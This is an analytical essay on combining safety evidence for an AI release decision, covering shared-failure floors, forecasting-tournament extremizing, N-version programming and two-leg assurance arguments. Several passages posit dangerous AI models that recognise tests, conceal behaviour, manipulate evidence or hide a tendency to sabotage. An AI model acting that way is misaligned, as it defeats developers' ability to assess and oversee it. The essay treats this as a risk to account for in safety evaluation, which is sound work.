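A 5% chance of shared failure raises the estimate from 0.09% to 0.6%. A 20% chance raises it to 2.2%, the same as the estimate from the evaluations alone, and about 97% of that risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. A fifth test with a ratio of 1/5 would then lower the estimate only from 2.24% to 2.19% if it rested on the same assumption, but to 0.46% if it did not. Evidence that reduced the chance of shared failure from 20% to 5% would be nearly as useful as that independent test.

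The calculation applies the original ratios only when the assumption holds. If the developer had already allowed for shared failure when estimating each ratio, the estimate would fall only slightly, from 0.64% to 0.60% when *s* is 5% and from 2.24% to 2.17% when *s* is 20%.

Correlated errors don't create such a floor. If the four results had been much cleaner, with each likelihood ratio squared, the estimate under an error correlation of 0.5 would fall from 1.6% to 0.24%, while the estimate under a 20% chance of shared failure would stay at 2.2%. Both problems can also occur together. With the original likelihood ratios, if *s* is 5% and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 whenever the assumption holds, the estimate is 2.1%, higher than either problem produces alone at these values.

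Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, derive a formula of the same form for software that checks whether a number is prime, as many encryption systems must. Each round of the standard check wrongly accepts a non-prime number with a probability of at most one in four, so 64 rounds should bring the chance of error down to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray cosmic ray may flip a bit in the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about one in four trillion if the code stays in memory for a month. The mathematical chance of error is already that small after about 21 rounds, so the other 43 barely reduce the total. The actual chance of accepting a non-prime number is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended one. Further rounds cannot remove this excess, but memory that detects and corrects flipped bits removes most of it.

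### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

The floor is closely related to the correction that Ord and colleagues proposed for arguments that may be flawed. Their formula requires estimates of how often such arguments are flawed and of how likely harm is when they are.

Ord and colleagues give some evidence on how often arguments fail. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher. They also note that hospital staff get 1–2% of doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Longer arguments have more steps that could contain errors. An analysis behind the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the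 probability of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, but needed about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

The argument did have a flaw, which went unnoticed for the accelerator's first five years. The analysts had relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had never destroyed the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would have much the same evidence even if such disasters were common. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year. So the original conclusion was right, but part of the evidence for it was much weaker than it had seemed.

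The chance of harm given a flawed argument is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues call it the most difficult part of the formula, and in their example they simply assume it is one in a thousand. For the Large Hadron Collider, they work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They see no good reason to believe it is that low.

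This problem also affects very small risk estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist who helped analyse the collider's safety spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of an error in the physics is far larger. The problem would also affect the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which sets a limit of one in ten million per year. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the yearly chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below one in 10,000 to meet that limit.

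A critic could object that the formula would forbid everything, since no argument can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with catastrophe, so not dropping one is just as likely to cause a catastrophe as dropping one. On that reply, the estimate for a real hazard depends on judgement.

In the release decision, however, the missing number has a natural value. If a failed assumption makes all four tests worthless, the developer is back where it started, with a 10% base rate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a fault in the test software makes every model's results look as clean as a safe model's. The clean results raise the chance of this fault slightly, to 21.7%, because dangerous models pass more easily when it is present. The estimate is then

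0.217 × 10% + 0.783 × 0.09% = 2.2%

which is exactly what the floor formula gives for *s* = 0.2.

The two inputs must describe the same kind of failure. Suppose the concern is deliberate concealment by dangerous models, and a fifth of dangerous models would conceal their behaviour. Before testing, the chance that a model would conceal is then only 2%, but a model that conceals is certain to be dangerous, so the answer is again 2.2%. A developer who combined the 2% from the concealment case with the 10% from the software case would get about 0.3%, roughly a seventh of the correct figure.

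Falling back on the base rate also makes the estimate depend on the number with the least evidence behind it. If *s* is 20%, a prior of 1% gives a final estimate of 0.2%, and a prior of 30% gives 8%. Tests that don't rely on the assumption would reduce that dependence.

### When unanimous results lower confidence

When lines of evidence share an assumption, more clean results may eventually stop helping and can even make the estimate worse. Gunn and colleagues illustrate this with a police identity parade, in which each witness tries to pick out the culprit from a line of people. Using earlier experiments, they suppose that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. They then add a 1% chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else, in which case each witness picks him 90% of the time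 whether or not he is guilty.

If the odds of guilt start out even, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. The probability falls to 88% with five unanimous witnesses and 59% with ten, and it never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Honest witnesses make many mistakes, so all ten would pick a guilty man in only about 0.14% of fair parades, compared with 35% of biased parades. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence of bias. Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in the Talmud, which records that the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, acquitted a defendant if its judges unanimously found him guilty.

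Safety tests can have this property if safe models often fail them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe model passes each test 90% of the time. A fifth of dangerous models can recognise tests and always pass, while the rest pass each test 30% of the time. Starting from the 10% base rate, three clean results lower the probability of danger to 3.3%. After ten clean results it rises to 6%, and after twenty to 15%, which is higher than before any testing. A safe model would pass all twenty tests only 12% of the time, so passing them all is evidence that the model can recognise tests.

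The probability rises only because a model that games the tests passes more often than a safe one does. In the prime-number check, a true prime passes every round, so more rounds never lower confidence. The effect also depends on how completely the tests have failed. Gunn and colleagues consider a faulty test that can still partly distinguish the two possibilities. As consistent results accumulate, confidence first falls because a fault seems more likely, then rises again because even weak evidence adds up. In that case the floor is temporary, though a developer might need far more tests than it can run to get past it.

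### Varied evidence and repeated evidence

If a shared assumption limits what repeated tests can achieve, the obvious remedy is different kinds of test. The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. Landes (2021) lists Keynes, Carnap and Hempel among those who discussed it. In 2002 and 2003, Bovens and Hartmann published a Bayesian model in which the thesis sometimes fails, as Claveau and Grenier recount.

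Two "safe" readings from one tool can be stronger evidence than one from each of two tools whose reliability is independent, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a tool for checking models has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it reports "safe" at random 30% of the time. Two "safe" readings from the same tool multiply the odds of safety by 3.8, while one from each of two tools multiplies them by only 3.4. An unreliable tool would report "safe" twice in a row only 9% of the time, so the repeated reading is good evidence that the tool works, which in this case outweighs the benefit of a second tool.

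Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, replaced random sources with systematically biased ones, which give the same answer every time, whatever the truth. If 30% of unreliable tools always report "safe", a second reading from the same tool adds nothing, and two readings from it multiply the odds by 1.8. Readings from two separate tools still multiply them by 3.4, so variety helps again. The hidden trigger and the model that recognises tests are both systematic failures. Repeating a test can show whether it is noisy, but a different test is needed to guard against a bias that would affect every repetition.

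Changing the model of unreliability didn't remove every exception to the variety of evidence thesis. Claveau also found that when sources are partly independent, a little more independence can sometimes weaken the support they give, though his counterexamples disappear under a different measure of partial independence. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, likewise find that the value of consistent results depends on how one models an unreliable source. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". A developer therefore can't justify a lower risk estimate just by counting its kinds of evidence. It needs to say how each kind might fail and whether the others would fail with it.

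### When nobody knows the correlation

An analyst often understands each source well but has little idea how the sources are related. Levy and Razin (2020), in *Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures*, study an analyst in this position who considers a range of possible correlations. A single number, *a*, limits the range. The analyst allows any combination of results to be up to *a* times more or less probable than if the sources were independent.

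When there are only two possibilities, such as dangerous and safe, the odds can be anywhere from 1/*a*² to *a*² times the odds from full multiplication. The developer's estimate of 0.09% becomes a range from 0.02% to 0.37% with *a* = 2, and from 0.004% to 2.3% with *a* = 5. A cautious developer might act on the top of the range. Levy and Razin report that after the 2008 financial crisis began, analysts at the rating agency Moody's took the worst outcome from their simulations and then made it worse by a further factor.

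A fixed limit on correlation gives less protection as sources accumulate. Suppose the developer has sixteen clean results with the same average strength as the original four. Full multiplication gives odds of danger of about one in 1.9 billion, and allowing for correlation with *a* = 5 raises them only to about one in 75 million. If there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would pass all sixteen tests anyway, the correct probability of danger is still 2.2%. Shared failure makes four clean results about 25 times as probable for a dangerous model as independence would imply, and sixteen about 41 million times as probable. To allow for it, the analyst would have to raise *a* with every new test or estimate the chance of shared failure directly.

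Levy and Razin find the same weakness in ratings of securities backed by large pools of loans. Suppose each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting, and a security fails only if at least 20% of the loans default. If the loans are independent, failure is almost impossible in a large enough pool. If the loans always default together, the security fails 5% of the time. For any fixed *a*, an analyst will give the security the top rating in both cases if the pool is large enough, even when using the worst correlation within the allowed range.

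## Forecasting tournaments: what extremizing gained and where it failed

In theory, the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which is impossible to tell from the forecasts alone. A track record of many people's forecasts of many events, checked against the outcomes, can help. Tournaments held for American intelligence agencies in the 2010s produced such a record, and the winning team extremized its forecasts.

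### The IARPA tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, sponsored four geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe how five university teams competed to find the best ways to collect and combine a crowd's forecasts. Their own team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. One question, released in September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. All the teams worked on the same questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) gives their horizons as a few weeks to several months.

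IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (IARPA added up the squares for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. The figures below use the single square.)

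The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probabilistic reasoning. At the end of each year it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. To produce its official forecasts, the project averaged the volunteers' log-odds, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records or high effort. It then multiplied the average by a factor estimated from the data. A factor above 1 extremized the forecast by pushing it away from 50%, rather than away from a base rate.

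This method beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%, according to Mellers and colleagues, but that figure measures the whole system. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues attribute the Good Judgment Project's lead to training, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and markets, and the selection of top forecasters, as well as to its aggregation algorithms. AI Impacts notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) that individual superforecasters did almost as well as the official forecasts, and that one of them beat the algorithm in the second year. Much of the algorithm's success may therefore have come from using the best forecasters' predictions.

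### What extremizing added

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a rule for extremizing log-odds on forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. The rule outperformed several widely used ones. They argued that it is unlikely to overfit, or match chance patterns in the data, because it has only one adjustable number. However, even one number can be overfitted when there are only 69 outcomes.

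A smaller comparison avoids that problem. Satopää and colleagues applied their model of information overlap to forecasts that 44 superforecasters made in the tournament's second year. The forecasts covered 123 events, 23 of which happened. The model estimates the overlap separately for each event, using the forecasts but no outcomes. It can do this because well-informed forecasts tend to lie further from the prior, and forecasters who share evidence tend to give similar answers.

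| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always forecasting the base rate of 19% | 0.152 |
| Average probability | 0.132 |
| Average log-odds | 0.128 |
| Extremizing based on estimated overlap | 0.123 |

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities improved the score by 0.004, and extremizing improved it by another 0.005, or about 4%. The extremized forecasts were also better calibrated. Satopää and colleagues presented this as an illustration of their model rather than a thorough test. The model also assumed a prior of one half, although only 19% of the events happened. Some of the gain may have come from pushing low forecasts lower on questions where "no" was usually right. That part of the gain would occur even if the forecasters had no separate information.

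Small gains from extremizing also call for caution because they can arise by chance. An expert whom AI Impacts interviewed thought that extremizing's success in the tournaments had been a fluke, because one would expect it to help a little most of the time and hurt a lot occasionally. Suppose that events forecast at 90% happen 90% of the time, and someone extremizes those forecasts to 95%. The score improves by 0.0075 when the event happens and worsens by 0.0925 when it doesn't, so extremizing is harmful on average. Yet it would still improve the total score 39% of the time over twenty such questions, and 21% of the time over a hundred.

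The project's combined method beat its alternatives in each of the four years, which would be unlikely if extremizing were harmful. But the method also weighted forecasters by skill and forecasts by age, and those adjustments could have offset some harm from extremizing.

### Who needed it

Extremizing helped most with ordinary forecasters. Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needed very little or no extremizing. Team members knew a lot and shared what they knew, so each forecast already reflected most of the group's evidence. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise higher also seemed to need less extremizing.

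The second finding complicates the same paper's advice to expect more extremizing as expertise rises. That advice holds if the experts know different things, but if they have all read the same reports, greater expertise brings each of them closer to what the whole group knows and leaves less for pooling to add. A safety team's seniority therefore doesn't show how far a developer should extremize its estimate.

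In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) used the 2021 BIN (bias, information and noise) model to examine where the gains came from. A forecaster who habitually overestimates the chance of change is biased, one who reacts to irrelevant news is noisy, and one who missed a relevant report lacks information. Averaging can cancel noise, but the usual argument for extremizing is that forecasters hold separate information.

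They fitted the model to all four years of the Good Judgment Project's data, using yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days. A month before the outcome, averaging the probabilities of untrained people working alone reduced noise, which improved their expected Brier score by about 0.07. Averaging also added bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, so the net gain was about 0.05. Averaging on the probit scale avoided most of that 0.02 loss, but it still worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

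The most accurate statistical method in the comparison was a Bayesian one that extremizes by pushing the combined forecast away from one half, more strongly for larger crowds. About half of its improvement over individual forecasters came from reducing noise, and the rest came from reducing bias and merging separate information. Reducing bias mattered more long before the outcome, while merging information mattered more shortly before it, when attentive forecasters could learn things from the news that others had missed.

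The Bayesian method had two limits that matter for small groups of colleagues. With only five untrained forecasters, it was about as accurate as plain probit averaging. In crowds of ten made up almost entirely of teammates, it did worse than plain averaging. Teammates have already exchanged their information, so most of their remaining disagreement is noise. The method treated some of that noise as separate information and extremized because of it.

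### A fixed factor on Metaculus

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compares pooling rules on a different crowd, using 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Sevilla worried that choosing the best extremizing factor after seeing the outcomes would overstate its value, so Sevilla included the factor that Neyman and Roughgarden had derived from theory, which is close to 1.73 for a large crowd. Sevilla applied this factor to log-odds, which their theorem doesn't cover.

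The table shows the versions that give recent forecasts more weight. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasting 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes" | 0.230 | 0.652 |
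| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Average log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Log-odds extremized from one half by a fitted factor of 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds extremized from one half by the theoretical factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log-odds extremized from 36% by the theoretical factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The theoretical factor did as well as the fitted one, which suggests that the gain was not just overfitting. Measuring from the base rate doubled the improvement in the Brier score, from 0.005 to 0.010. However, nobody knew the base rate, 36%, until the questions had resolved. Sevilla found weak evidence that the share of "yes" answers had been stable over time, in which case a forecaster could have estimated it beforehand. Giving recent forecasts extra weight helped more than either correction, improving the score of the average log-odds from 0.130 to 0.116.

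Neyman had reservations about using the theory this way, because it isn't clear what the forecasters' common prior is on a site like Metaculus, and the theorem's measure of success may not be the one that matters. Neyman thought the choice of extremizing factor should ultimately rest on data.

But a factor fitted to old data can go out of date. One critic of fitted factors noted that Metaculus's crowd was, by the site's own measure, 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. Some factor will always improve the past scores of a crowd that wasn't perfectly calibrated, but it won't help much once the forecasters have corrected themselves. When the critic refitted the factor before each new question, using the hundred most recent ones, the result over about 200 questions was almost indistinguishable from the plain average of log-odds. Sevilla's test used most of the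 site's resolved questions, so its gains include the earlier period. Metaculus forecasters can also see the crowd's current forecast, so they have less separate information to contribute than people working alone.

### When the average is too extreme

The extremizing factor fitted on Metaculus was the same for every question. Lichtendahl and colleagues let the correction vary with the forecasts and found that the best rule often extremizes the average but sometimes makes it less extreme.

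An example adapted from their paper shows how this can happen. Two analysts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default, when the underlying default rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each has seen two past borrowers. One saw two defaults and says 3/4, while the other saw one default and says 1/2, so their average is 0.625. If they saw four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted and the right answer is 0.667. If they both saw the same defaulting borrower, they saw only three borrowers between them, two of whom defaulted, and the right answer is 0.6. In that case the average counts the shared borrower twice, so it has to be moved towards the base rate of one half.

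In an early version of the work, Lichtendahl and colleagues pooled three statistical models' forecasts of loan defaults and defective cars, using data on about a million mortgages and 73,000 used cars. Of these, 8.5% of the loans defaulted and 12.3% of the cars were defective. Their best rule extremized the average in 79.6% of the mortgage cases and 81.3% of the car cases, but it improved the log score by only about 1% over simple averaging in each study. Simple averaging did slightly worse than the best of the three models, so adding the weaker models with equal weight had made the forecasts less accurate.

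The later version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, covers more data sets, and the share of antiextremized cases ranges from 18% to 73%. Antiextremizing was much more common when the forecasts bracketed the base rate, with some above it and others below. A developer can check for this pattern without knowing any outcomes. The four safety teams' estimates all lie between 2.2% and 5.3%, so they don't bracket the 10% base rate. If the interpretability team had reported 15%, the estimates would bracket it, and pushing the average further down would be harder to justify.

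### The case for applying this to safety evidence

The argument for extremizing applies outside politics, and the mortgage and car studies support it at base rates close to the 10% in the running example. Their three models were trained on the same records, so they were hardly independent, yet extremizing was still right about four times in five. Tests of an AI model's answers, attacks on it, examinations of its internal workings and reports from real use seem at least as varied as three algorithms trained on one table of loans.

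Tournament results also answer a common objection to putting numbers on unique events, which is that the numbers are too subjective. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case preferred verbal grades for this reason. Forecasts about wars and treaties are subjective too, but Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points made them significantly less accurate, so the small differences between their numbers contained real information. Verbal descriptions can lose such information. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs who put the chance of success at roughly 30% told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance", and he allegedly thought they meant a higher probability.

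This is a good argument for asking safety teams for probabilities and averaging their log-odds. It also supports measuring any correction from the base rate, which worked better on Metaculus. It is weaker support for a particular extremizing factor, because the Metaculus record doesn't show that four safety teams need the same correction as a public crowd.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Safety teams at one company are more like the tournament's teams than its forecasters who worked alone, and extremizing teammates' forecasts helped little or made the combined estimate worse. The case for extremizing is stronger if each safety team has studied only its own result. A developer that wants to extremize should therefore collect the teams' estimates before they share their findings with each other.

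The tournament results also provide little evidence about very small probabilities. The base rates were 19% among the superforecasters' questions and 36% on Metaculus. Before analysing the data, Satopää and colleagues replaced forecasts of 0% with 0.1% in the superforecaster study and with 1% in the later BIN study. The results can't show whether extremizing works when it moves an estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the range where many release decisions would lie.

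A mistake there would barely change the Brier score anyway. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% scores worse than a forecast of 1% by less than 0.0001 on average. The gains from extremizing in the superforecaster and Metaculus tests were around fifty times larger. A method could therefore win a tournament by being slightly better on ordinary questions while understating the probability of rare dangers tenfold. The log score is more sensitive to such errors, but it also needs enough questions for some of the rare events to happen.

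AI developers have too few outcomes to test whether extremizing makes their risk estimates more accurate. Suppose each released model has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident, but a developer extremizes its estimates to 0.2%. If the releases are independent, there is a 67% chance that twenty will pass without a serious incident. The lower estimate would then score better, although it was too low by a factor of ten. The outcomes are also harder to determine than in a tournament, where a question about Serbia's candidacy for the European Union has an answer by a fixed date, because a model that goes a year without visible harm may still have a dangerous property.

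Errors also have different consequences in the two settings. A tournament penalises a forecast that is ten points too high as much as one that is ten points too low, but a developer that underestimates the danger may release a harmful model. Reporting the best estimate and setting a stricter release threshold is a clearer way to account for this than using a smaller extremizing factor, which mixes up the estimate with the decision.

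Uncertainty about overlap, by contrast, does belong in the estimate. Suppose the developer thinks the four results are equally likely to amount to one piece of evidence or to four separate ones. The probability of danger is 3.2% in the first case and 0.09% in the second, so the overall probability is the average, 1.6%. Using a total weight of 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4, would give only 0.55%. A developer that doesn't know the overlap should therefore use an estimate closer to the cautious 3.2% than the halfway weight would give, even before considering the harm a mistake could cause.

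The hardest difference to fix is that, in AI safety, a shared failure can affect every case at once. Tournament forecasters answered hundreds of questions on unrelated subjects, so a mistaken view of Russian politics had a limited effect on the overall score. If a family of AI models can recognise tests, that ability may distort all four kinds of evidence about one model and then about its successor. An extremizing factor fitted to questions about elections and treaties doesn't allow for the possibility that the model being assessed is manipulating the evidence.

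### Building a record for safety forecasts

A developer could collect some of the missing data by having its safety teams forecast precise questions that bear on the larger one. Philip Tetlock, one of the Good Judgment Project's leaders, has proposed this method for questions that are too distant or vague to score, and AI Impacts calls it "Bayesian question clustering." The teams could forecast whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a month, or whether a model will pass a threshold on a new evaluation. After enough of these questions had resolved, the developer could see whether its teams were calibrated and whether extremizing their average would have helped. It would need to fit the extremizing factor on some questions, test it on later ones, and repeat the test as the teams improved.

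The base rate also needs evidence. In the discussion of Sevilla's test, one commenter suggested asking a second group, trained in calibration but without specialist knowledge, to forecast the same questions without much research. The group's average forecast could be used as the experts' common prior. In a safety setting, this group could see a general description of the model but none of the test results. If this group and the teams were both calibrated, the gap between their estimates would roughly measure what the teams had learned.

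Such a record would be most useful for dangers that appear quickly. Outside testers can determine whether a safeguard breaks, but if a model had a hidden tendency to sabotage, every short-term question might still have a reassuring answer. An extremizing factor fitted to those questions would describe how the teams' evidence overlaps when the tests work. The developer would still have to estimate separately the chance that all the tests had failed together.

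## Safety engineering: independent designs, two-part arguments and computed confidence

AI developers have few outcomes to learn from about how often their tests fail together, but safety engineers have studied a similar problem for decades. They often install two or three devices to do one job, so that it still gets done if one device fails. This helps much less if the devices tend to fail together, and experiments have measured how often they do. Engineers have also tried, with less success, to calculate how much confidence several arguments for safety should give.

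### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a majority of three will fail on about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using paired programs to control the flaps of its A310 aircraft, and Swedish State Railways was using them for signals.

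In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the acceptance test wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers ran the accepted programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

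The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

Majority voting still improved reliability. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that a single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, while a majority vote of three versions failed on about 4 in 100,000. The vote was therefore about 18 times as reliable as a single version. It would have been more than 600 times as reliable if the versions had failed independently.

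About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. In some cases, different programmers made the same mistake. For example, a program could check whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Other joint failures came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs that affected the same inputs. The common faults all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them.

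Knight and Leveson studied one small problem and accepted that their result might not extend to other programs. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that his group's experiments had never tested independence statistically. A NASA study of 20 versions had done so and also rejected independence.

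According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. However, versions written by one model may share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model of these joint failures. Its main idea is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If the teams work separately, two versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

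P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The second is the variation in difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative. Separately written versions therefore fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If these failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 25 inputs in a million. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2,500 in a million, or 100 times as many. A majority vote among three versions doesn't help in this example, because the majority is wrong on half of the hard inputs, just as a single version is.

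The same reasoning applies to safety tests, with dangerous models in place of inputs and tests in place of versions. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models. If all dangerous models are equally hard to catch, 4% of them will get past both tests. If 20% of dangerous models always get past a test and the rest never do, 20% will get past both. Keeping the safety teams apart stops them from copying one another's judgements, but it doesn't make the difficult models easier to catch.

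Testing and debugging make each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines. If developers run the same tests on every version and fix every fault they find, only the faults that those tests missed remain. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest that people who write tests make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

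### Different methods and common causes

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods, such as different algorithms or programming languages. An input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method has its own measure of difficulty:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose each method has a set of hard inputs, making up 1% of all inputs, on which it fails half the time. If the two sets don't overlap, the methods never fail together. If they share a tenth of their inputs, the methods fail together on 250 inputs in a million, which is ten times the rate under independence and a tenth of the rate if the two sets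 were identical.

This gives a developer a reason to both test a model's behaviour and examine its internal workings. A model that hides its behaviour well is hard to catch with behavioural tests, but may be no harder than average to catch with a probe of its internals. The benefit depends on which models each method misses, and different techniques may still miss the same ones.

The benefit of design diversity is hard to measure even in ordinary software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that diverse versions are more reliable than one version, but no agreement about how much more. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. For example, to be 95% confident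 that two programs fail together on fewer than one input in a billion, testers would need to run about three billion inputs without a joint failure.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with physical equipment. Identical channels protect a reactor if one breaks, but a design fault may disable them all. Nuclear plants therefore commonly use channels of different designs, each able to shut down the reactor, as Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*.

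To estimate the remaining risk of common-cause failure, engineers often use the beta factor, written β. This is the share of a component's failures that have a cause affecting all the similar components at once. If each component fails with probability *q*, then for two components

P(both fail) ≈ β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]²

Suppose two pumps each fail to start one time in 1,000, and β is 10%. Both will fail about one time in 10,000, rather than one in a million. A third pump of the same kind would barely help, because a common cause would disable it too.

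If four safety tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and β is 10%, about 2.1% of dangerous models will pass all four, compared with 0.16% under independence. Nearly all of the 2.1% comes from the common cause, and that part remains however many tests are added, as it does with a shared assumption. A plant operator can estimate β from records of equipment failures, but an AI developer would need a comparable record of dangerous models that had passed several tests.

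### Arguments with two legs

Engineers can also use two separate arguments, or "legs", to support the same safety claim. One leg might rely on testing and the other on a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood analysed such arguments in 2003, treating the second leg much like a second version of a program. It guards against the possibility that the first leg rests on a false assumption. If the claim is secure as long as either leg is sound, the remaining doubt is

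P(both legs fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose the first leg has a 5% chance of failing and the second has a 10% chance. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.5%. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, that chance is 2.5%. If it fails in all of them, the chance is still 5%, so the second leg adds no confidence.

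Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use the same percentages. They call the independent calculation the "product of doubts" and get 99.5% confidence. They then suppose that the assessor is only 90% sure that the legs are independent, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%. This is too pessimistic, because the first leg alone gives 95% even if the legs overlap completely. Weighting the independent and completely overlapping cases by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

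The product of doubts can also be far too optimistic. The calculation is valid if "doubt" means the chance that a leg's reasoning fails. But Bloomfield and Rushby measure confidence in evidence by the probability that the claim is true given that evidence. That probability already includes the prior, so multiplying the doubts counts the prior again for every leg. For the four teams' reports in the running example, this gives a risk of about one in 900,000, while full multiplication gives 0.09%, or about one in 1,100.

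### When a second favourable leg lowers confidence

In 2007 Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian network to study an argument that combined testing with mathematical verification. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. In one plausible example, adding verification reduced the doubt that remained after testing by two-thirds.

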